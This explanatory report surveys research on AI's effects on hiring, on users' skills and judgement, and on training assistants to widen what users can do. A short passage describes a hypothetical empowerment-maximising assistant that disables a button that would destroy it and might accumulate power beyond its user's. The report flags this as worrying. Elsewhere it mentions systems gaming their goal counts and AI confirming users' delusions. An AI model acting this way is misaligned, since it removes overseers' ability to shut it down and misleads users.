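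Anthropic has also studied its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that output per person rose as employees adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention had become the bottleneck. When hiring, managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise.

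Over the same period, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Researchers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) questioned the motives behind the study, which appeared when the company was expected to go public. Few other firms use AI as intensively or grow as fast.

### Why incumbents gain and newcomers are not hired

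A firm can make every employee more productive, dismiss nobody and still almost stop hiring. Suppose that 100 people work at a support centre, ten of them leave each year, and the workload grows by 5 per cent. Without AI, the centre needs 105 people next year, so it hires 15. If AI raises output per person by 15 per cent, as in the customer-support study, the centre needs about 91 people (105 divided by 1.15). It still has 90, so it hires one. Those 90 have better tools and safe jobs, but layoff records do not include the 14 people the centre would otherwise have hired.

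If AI then stopped improving, the centre would need about 96 people the year after, and would again hire 15. A single jump in productivity thus causes only a temporary drop in hiring. In the ADP data the gap for young workers has kept widening for more than three years, which suggests either that AI keeps taking over more work or that firms have changed whom they want to hire. (How fast the workload grows depends in turn on how much more customers buy at lower prices.)

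According to Anthropic's figures, its staff tripled within a year, while the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. If technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled, but there were a third fewer than there would have been if their share had stayed the same.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the missing hires are mostly young because AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Recent graduates have mostly codified knowledge. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern for young workers is hard to separate from the effect of education, but the pattern for experienced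 workers holds after adjusting for it.

Beginners also do the tasks that senior staff used to delegate. Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the database themselves. The tool amplified the executives and replaced the analysts the company would otherwise have hired. Another company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an AI agent began checking documents against its rules. Neely points out that a hiring freeze is also easier than layoffs, because the company doesn't have to announce it and the people affected aren't there to object.

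This is compatible with the customer-support study, in which novices gained most. The tool in that study only suggested replies, and a person had to send them. If such a tool makes a beginner nearly as good as a veteran, firms should want more beginners, who are cheaper to employ. But when an AI system can deal with the customer itself, the firm no longer needs the beginner. The study also measured how much novices gained once they had the job, and those gains don't help people who aren't hired.

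Each firm has a reason to let other firms train beginners, since a junior employee costs money for years and may then move to a competitor. If most firms do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire. Huxiu reports that some law firms in the Anthropic study have found a partial solution. AI drafts the documents that junior lawyers used to write, and the juniors now review the drafts with a senior lawyer to develop their judgment.

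## Do users keep their skills and their own judgement?

People who have AI do a task for them usually learn less from the task and do worse on their own afterwards. People who ask AI for hints or explanations mostly avoid this, and some learn more than they would have without AI. Whether experts lose skills they already have is much less certain. A small share of users also let AI decide what to believe, what is right or how to act, and they tend to approve of those conversations.

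Productivity figures can't show what workers can do without AI, because the workers still have the tool when their output is measured. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, but not whether anyone is forming new ones.

Performance with AI can be a misleading guide to ability without it. In one experiment, people played a game where the goal was to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Those with AI help finished with 27 on average and those without it with 22, but the two groups did not reliably differ in later rounds without AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that the people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, so the help may not have made them worse.

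### Practising with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third, according to Knowledge at Wharton, had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

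GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent, according to another version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In the exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students. Contractor and Reyes (2026) convert the 17 per cent to 0.19 standard deviations in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. If scores follow a bell curve, the average GPT Base student still did better than about 42 per cent of the students who had never had AI.

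The two chatbots differed in more than the hints. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base made mistakes, which students copied without understanding them, so part of the gap may come from wrong answers. The students were also still learning the material during the experiment, so the exam shows that they learned less but doesn't show that they lost skills they already had.

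Adults can have the same problem when they learn on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a code library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. In a quiz without AI straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

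Scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
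| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups are very small, and people who asked questions may already have been keener to learn. The researchers also paid participants a flat fee for a session of about an hour and told them to work as fast as they could. Programmers who expected to use the library for years might have tried harder to understand it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes with AI. Participants worked on twelve fraction problems, some participants with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then on three more without it. Those who had used the sidebar solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone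 who solved fewer than three of the first twelve, and weak participants with GPT-5 could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand. The gap in problems solved was then 6 points instead of 17, and the gap in skipping could be due to chance.

In that second experiment, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Participants were not paid for correct answers and lost the AI without warning, so some may have done worse because they were annoyed rather than less able. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that such experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

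### When students learn more with AI

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. They scored 3.9 points higher a week later, though that gain could be due to chance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the first gain. Across 14 other trials, AI also raised students' scores on later unaided tests, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

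Most students who used AI in the experiment asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them, probably only six or seven, handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. Stronger evidence comes from six experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes. Each randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI for help instead of answers, and in four of them, including the one in Turkey, this raised later test scores.

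Differences in how long students spend on the work may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Nearly all the undergraduates used most of their 35 minutes, so those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading. Outside a laboratory, students can stop as soon as they have an answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. That study didn't assign AI at random, but it covers almost three years of ordinary use. Contractor and Reyes themselves don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

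### Do experts get worse?

The main evidence that experts lose existing skills comes from a study of Polish endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

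The study measured detection, which matters to patients, but it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Detection may have fallen because the patients differed between the two periods, or for some other reason, such as the season.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

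| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last periods could be due to chance in both groups. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a loss smaller than the Polish one is still possible. AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it, and they may never have come to rely on it. This trial had no comparison group either.

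Some professionals have improved. In an experiment reported by the newsletter The Signal, Autor and colleagues gave randomly chosen patent lawyers access to AI for three months. In a final test without AI, they did 0.32 standard deviations better than lawyers who hadn't had it. According to Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers were also trained to draft patents with AI, which may have contributed to the gain.

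### Letting AI decide

Users can keep all their skills and still let AI decide what they think. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this, calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead him about which species live there, pressure him into putting jobs before nature, or write a public comment for him that doesn't reflect his view.

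A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using a method that kept the conversations private. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each type of disempowerment in the rest, from "none" to "severe".

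| Type of potential | A severe case | How often severe cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

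Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word. Signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of cases, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice seldom return to say so.

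The rates for severe cases are less certain than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent rate. The examples are therefore better evidence than the exact rates. Anthropic employs two of the four researchers and makes both Claude and the models that did the rating.

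### What users like and what is good for them

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This matters because developers use such ratings to train their models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers during training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

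People usually rate a conversation before they know how its advice turns out. Some users who sent AI-written messages later regretted it and told the AI, "it wasn't me". But approval isn't always a mistake. Patients reasonably defer to doctors, and some users may want to defer to an AI even after thinking it over. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Students' opinions are also an unreliable guide to how much AI helps them learn. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who hadn't had AI thought it would have raised their second test score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had used it were close to the truth. The programmers who worked with AI also reported learning less than those who worked without it, so people sometimes notice when they learn less, but thumbs-up ratings don't measure this.

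In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mainly asked whether AI affects the parts of a job in which people most enjoy making their own choices. They had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks, and used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131. They then used patents to identify the tasks that AI is likely to affect, and compared these with tasks that it is less likely to affect. They also report that workers, when asked directly, say they prefer straightforward AI systems, whereas developers aim for politeness.

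Tasks that workers associated with freedom, happiness and creativity were more exposed to AI, and those involving relationships and emotional awareness were less exposed. The differences may be small, since the researchers counted anything above 0.1 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers used only human ratings, the results for freedom and happiness held, but the one for creativity did not. A task counts as exposed even if AI could only speed it up. An art director may gain freedom by sketching a layout and having AI produce variations, but loses it when only tidying up the AI's layouts.

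### The calculator reply

Losing a skill may be harmless if the tool that replaces it is always available. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anybody misses being able to. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument about sailors who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

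Calculators are cheap, reliable and nearly always at hand, and users own them. AI can fail or become unavailable, and users depend on a provider for it. But occasional failures need not outweigh its benefits. Suppose that AI raises an endoscopist's detection rate from 28 to 34 per cent, but relying on it lowers her unaided rate to 22 per cent. Her patients are still better off on average if the AI works in more than half of her examinations. The average is a poor guide, though, if the AI is most likely to fail in emergencies.

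A calculator's answer is usually wrong only because someone mistyped a number, and a person with a rough idea of the result can notice the mistake. Errors in AI-written code can be much harder to see, and finding errors was the skill that suffered most among the programmers Shen and Tamkin studied. As AI makes fewer mistakes, this problem shrinks and the comparison with calculators becomes more convincing for technical work. It doesn't become as convincing for personal decisions, because these depend partly on what the person wants. If a woman deciding whether to leave her husband has stopped working out for herself what she wants, she can't tell whether the AI's advice suits her.

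The reply is weakest for newcomers. Children usually learn arithmetic before they rely on calculators, and today's senior professionals learned their work before they had AI. Cline (2026) describes how lawyers acquire judgement over years of drafting documents that a senior colleague marks up. If AI writes the drafts, juniors lose that practice. In the patent-lawyer experiment, the lasting gains went mainly to senior lawyers, while juniors produced more good results but also more poor ones.

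*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar divide among 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Those whose practice showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for programmers who had qualified for elite contests. These contests may select for people who use AI to practise more effectively, so experience may not explain the difference.

Results from medicine are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those trained with AI did better once they worked independently. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the inexperienced doctors in Norway didn't get worse either. In colonoscopy, the AI only points out possible polyps. The trainee still guides the camera, examines what the AI has marked and decides what to do,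 so she practises most of the task, much more than a junior lawyer does when given a finished draft.

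## Can a model be trained to increase what its user can do?

Researchers have trained assistants to widen their users' options. In one small experiment, people landed a simulated spacecraft about twice as often when their copilot's training included this aim. Such training doesn't depend on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues recommend adding empowerment to the models that score answers during training. Measuring what a user can do is difficult, because the best-known measure also counts options that nobody wants.

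### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for an aim that would suit any animal or robot. A bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money all have more options. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the largest amount of information that an actor's choices can carry into the actor's later perceptions. Researchers working on assistants usually replace those perceptions with later states of the world.

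Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another. Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and picks one at random. Somebody who didn't see her choose would need two yes-or-no questions to find out which door she took. Seeing her in one of the rooms answers both questions, so her choice and her location share 2 bits of information. Each doubling of the options adds one bit, so if an assistant unlocks four more rooms, giving her eight to choose from, the total rises to 3 bits.

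For actions a and later states s, the formula is:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

With four doors, p(s|a) is 1 for the room behind the chosen door and p(s) is 1/4, so the result is log₂ 4 = 2. Empowerment is the highest value that I(A; S) can reach under any way of choosing actions:

empowerment = max I(A; S), over all p(a)

Without the maximum, a woman who always went to the kitchen would score zero, because an observer would learn nothing new from her location. Empowerment measures what she could influence, whether or not she does.

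Her empowerment depends on how many different rooms she can reach and how reliably she can reach the one she chooses, not just on the number of doors. If two of the four doors lead to the same room, she has 1.58 bits. If all four lead to different rooms, but she uses a powered wheelchair that takes her to the room she chose 70 per cent of the time and to each of the other three 10 per cent of the time, she has 0.64 bits. If the wheelchair doesn't respond to her choice at all, she has none. An assistant could therefore help her either by unlocking rooms or by making the wheelchair more reliable.

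The formula does not measure usefulness. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it. The flash adds to the creature's empowerment even if it serves no purpose.

### Guessing the goal or widening the options

An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal can either infer it from her behaviour and work towards it, or make more outcomes possible and let her choose. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, a robot could carry her to where it thinks she is going, or clear the hallway so that she can walk wherever she likes.

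*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) compared these designs on a grid where a simulated person walks towards a goal and an assistant can move blocks too heavy for her. The table shows the results when four blocks surrounded her at the start.

| Method | What the assistant assumed | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
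| Goal inference | Two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference | Any square could be the goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | Nothing about goals | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was much faster when the assistant had a short list that included the right goal. When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. She then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the two were stuck. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would have moved the block away.

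Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. One version of the copilot was trained with a reward only for landing. The other also received a small bonus for keeping the craft in states from which random actions led to widely different positions, a rough stand-in for empowerment that is fast to compute. People landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the bonus and 17 per cent without it.

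The copilot with the bonus mostly steadied the craft. Some players said this left them less control over the side thrusters, though most could work with it. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere and a landed one can't. This prevented the players from landing, which was what they wanted to do.

Many goals involve giving up options in this way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that having a child limits a family's choice of holiday destinations, and warns that assistants shouldn't stop people from having children for that reason. A translator who accepts a large contract gives up other work for a month, so an assistant that kept all her options open would never let her sign it.

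Goal inference has also improved. In *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant that helped simulated people reach goals it had not seen before, and did so better than assistants trained by imitation. Users can also tell a language model what they want, which narrows down the possible goals much more than watching someone walk across a grid. The case for ignoring goals is strongest when users can't describe what they want or haven't decided yet.

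### Nine bits of useless switches

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect that empowerment will usually help. It uses "effective empowerment", which measures the information in the actions people actually take instead of the maximum they could achieve. The paper proves that, over a long enough period, a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that she is more likely to choose better actions, that she can eventually reach every state of the world, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over those states.

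The paper's assistant did well with simulated cooks in Overcooked, a game about preparing meals together. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant and cook scored 91 points, compared with 39 when the assistant instead inferred the cook's aims and 69 when it moved at random. But nearly everything the assistant could influence in this game was related to cooking. In ordinary life, people's goals are far from evenly spread across the things an assistant could influence. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies.

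*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can keep her from attaining anything she wants. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and the assistant can either give her a board with seven switches or let her pursue her goals, but not both. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With her goals, she can reach one of the four at the first, second or third move, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The assistant gives her the board because it allows more possible histories.

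Mutual information also stays the same when an interface is scrambled. If the kitchen door now leads to the cellar and the cellar door to the study, the woman in the hall still has 2 bits of empowerment, though she ends up in the wrong room until she learns the new layout. The same is true of a keyboard with its keys shuffled.

Somebody who can reliably attain any one of many separate goals must have high empowerment, so low empowerment is a warning sign. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments without useless switches or scrambling. Empowerment and a score based on attaining goals tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.58, but the state with the highest empowerment often didn't have the highest goal score.

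### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring power by the goals a person could attain. For each goal g that she might have, C(g) is the probability that she would attain it if she tried, with a deduction for delay. Her power in bits is:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. A person who can be sure of reaching any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. If her attempts to reach each room succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives 0 bits. Two rooms she can be sure of reaching would give her 1 bit. The useless switches add nothing, because they don't help her attain any goal.

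This measure also allows for human error. Suppose a user picks the option she wants eleven times as often as any other single option. With two options, she gets the right one 92 per cent of the time and scores 0.75 bits. With ten, she gets it 55 per cent of the time and scores 1.6 bits. With a hundred, she gets it 10 per cent of the time and scores 0 bits. Ten options is the best number by this measure, whereas an assistant that maximised Klyubin's measure would keep adding more.

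A user may dislike a menu on which she picks the wrong item almost half the time. If the designer sets ζ to 3, the best menu shrinks to five options, and she gets what she wants 73 per cent of the time. The designer's choice of ζ therefore determines how much the assistant narrows her options, and the balance she would prefer cannot be derived mathematically.

Other consequences look sensible. An assistant following this objective would sometimes ask for confirmation, because a command may be a mistake. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, with a 10 per cent error rate, it asks once and then obeys.

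The consequences for the AI system's own power are more worrying. Under most of the conditions Heitzig and Potham examine, the assistant lets its user pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because the user would permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power than the user does, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham think it's debatable whether this is a problem as long as people gain power too. But a system can pursue its users' power and still accumulate its own, so developers would need to limit the system's power separately.

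The basic version also ignores dependence, because it counts what users can do while the assistant is working. If a translator forgets how to draft but her tool never fails, her score stays the same. To correct this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or against its users. Teaching her to draft could then raise her score, because she might have to work without the tool.

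So far, the support for this proposal is mathematical and comes from small invented situations. The world model it requires would be hard to build. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, don't claim that either measure is a safe objective alone, and they point out that a system could cheat by influencing which goals it counts. An assistant that empowers only its own user can also harm other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found this in 27 to 96 per cent of its generated grid worlds, depending on the set-up.

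Heitzig and Potham also describe a compromise with goal inference. The assistant would give more weight to goals that the user probably has, and adjust the weights as it learned more about her. If it guessed wrong, it would be less useful for her real goal but would still give that goal some weight.

### Stopping where the user has a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such models often start well but write too much, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. The paper's method, Empower, trains a model to stop before it writes too much. The training requires only finished texts, not ratings or records of which suggestions people accepted.

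The researchers cut a text at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. The longest continuation for which the product of these probabilities stays above a threshold becomes a training example, which teaches the assistant to write that much and then stop.

Suppose a contract says "governed by the laws of Germany" and the cut comes after "by". The model gives "the" a probability of 0.99, "laws" 0.98, "of" 0.97 and "Germany" 0.5. The combined probability is 0.94 after "of" and 0.47 after "Germany". With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write "the laws of" and leave the country to the user. In programming, it would write the boilerplate, the routine code that hardly varies between programs.

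An inequality connects this with empowerment:

I(next word; later text) ≤ H(next word)

H is the entropy of the next word, which is its average uncertainty in bits. The user's choice of word can't carry more than H bits of information into the later text. If the word was easy to predict, she gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant write it.

Ellis and colleagues can't observe the user's true probabilities, so they use a language model's estimates. They also judge the uncertainty from the one continuation the user actually wrote, not from an average over everything she might have written. And they assume that users would accept any text they would have written themselves. The method identifies passages where the user could have had little influence over the rest of the text, but it never calculates how much influence she has.

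This approximation can fail in two ways. A word can be hard to predict but unimportant, as when "start" and "begin" would both work, so the assistant may stop for no good reason. More seriously, a word that is predictable for most writers may be a real decision for this one. If a translator wants to keep a clause vague but nearly every similar contract is precise, the assistant will confidently write the precise version, which she can reject only if she notices it.

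The stopping point also depends on how much information the model has. In the experiments, the model that estimated the probabilities was given the code so far but not the problem the code had to solve. If it had also been given the problem, or years of the user's earlier work, it could have predicted more of the text, and the assistant would have stopped later. With a perfect predictor, the assistant would never stop. So a threshold that leaves the important decisions to the user today may not leave her any once the model improves.

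### What the coding experiments found

Although the method is meant for human writing, the training texts came from a language model. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution by Google's Gemma 3. Gemma also simulated the user, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding a few tokens of its own. In a second set of tests, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama wrote the training solutions and simulated the user. The table shows the share of 554 new problems that the assistant and simulated user solved together.

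| Simulated user | Assistant model | Empower | Best other fine-tuning | Best without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The other fine-tuned models learned from the same texts but wrote a fixed or random number of tokens, so the comparison shows that the choice of stopping point matters. With Gemma as the user, Empower solved on average about twice as many problems as the best of these models, a smaller increase than the 192 per cent in the paper's abstract. With Llama as the user, ordinary fine-tuning made the assistants worse, and the 2-point lead for Qwen 8B could be due to chance.

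The tests don't show how many problems the simulated user would have solved alone. They can establish that Empower is a better way to train this kind of assistant, but not that the assistant increased what its user could do.

The experiment with real programmers has a similar gap. Eighteen people worked on a problem for 25 minutes without AI, then on the same problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was Llama 8B trained with Empower, at a looser threshold of 1 in 16, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

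| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

By these figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. They preferred Empower even though it wrote less for them, which is encouraging because companies often compete by making their tools do more. But they may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues could have tested this by comparing Empower with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but chose them differently. They also don't report whether people solved more of the problem with Empower.

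The experiments used small models that completed a few words at a time on competition problems. Many programmers now give an agent a whole task. The same principle could apply to agents if they did the predictable steps and stopped before the others. Ellis and colleagues expect that it will, but they did not test it.

### Predicting what the user would have written

*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes that the model continue where Empower stops. If a user asked for an essay on the American Civil War, the model would predict the essay she would write after several hours of research. For a request to book a table at a Thai restaurant, it would predict which restaurant she would choose after careful thought.

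The argument for this is mainly about safety. A prediction of what a user would do has a right answer, at least in principle, whereas nobody can say exactly how a perfectly helpful assistant would behave. Autocompletion would work against its user only if she was about to type something against her own interests. The post also speculates, without evidence, that a model that starts as such a predictor would be slower to learn to cheat when developers later train it to maximise a score.

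A model that accurately predicts what its user would write with more time will also reproduce her mistakes. A translator with more time would catch her slips, but she might still be wrong about what a legal term means. The model would then repeat that error in a polished draft, which she would find convincing because it matches what she already believed. An assistant not trained to imitate her could have corrected the error.

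Another limit of imitation, which the post concedes, is that predicting what users would produce alone will never lead to superhuman work. One way to go further is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can ask the model for help. The improved model then helps the person do better work, which the next model learns to imitate, and so on.

But the right answer becomes less clear as the imagined situation gets further from real life. Nobody knows what a user would write if she spent a year on an email to her manager. If she had a million dollars to spend on a story, she would hire other people, and the model would have to predict what they would do too, including any who might deceive her. The proposal therefore becomes riskier the more it adds to what the user can already do.

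Empowerment gives a way to judge the remaining worry that a perfect prediction would leave the user with nothing to do. If the draft comes out the same whatever she does today, her present actions share no information with it, even if every sentence sounds like her. She may not mind this for a routine email. But if she hasn't yet decided whether to accept a client's terms, her old emails don't contain the answer, and the model would be making the decision for her. If she has changed her mind since writing them, the draft will reflect what she used to want.

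## Which ways of sharing work leave the user in charge?

Users stay in charge of shared work if they make the choices that matter to them and can correct mistakes before they become hard to fix. Taking part more often doesn't guarantee either. In one recent experiment, people who answered an AI's questions checked its work less carefully afterwards. In another, employees who had to follow a fixed procedure for using AI wrote worse documents than colleagues who used it as they liked.

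### Sliders or agents

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated how much users should hand over to software. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces with quick, reversible actions whose effects users see at once. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, which users narrowed down with sliders. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued for software agents, which learn a user's interests and act while the user does something else. One of her group's agents sold second-hand CDs. The owner could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months, and the agent would do the haggling.

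Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility, which he thought people would accept only for results they controlled and could predict. He also thought that people notice things they would never have told an agent to look for. For example, his team saw odd lines of dots on a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases, and these turned out to be cases from drug raids that officials had processed together. Maes replied that computer networks had become too complex to handle with sliders, and that people don't want to do everything themselves. She gave the example of her car, which she wouldn't repair herself even if the engine had a perfect interface.

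By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman mostly agreed. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted hidden automation, such as a car engine that adjusts itself, if the driver can still predict what the car will do. But Maes had limited her agents to tasks where errors, such as recommending the wrong web page, do little harm. Agents now change bookings and buy supplies, so the question of when they should act without asking matters much more.

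### When should software act, ask or wait?

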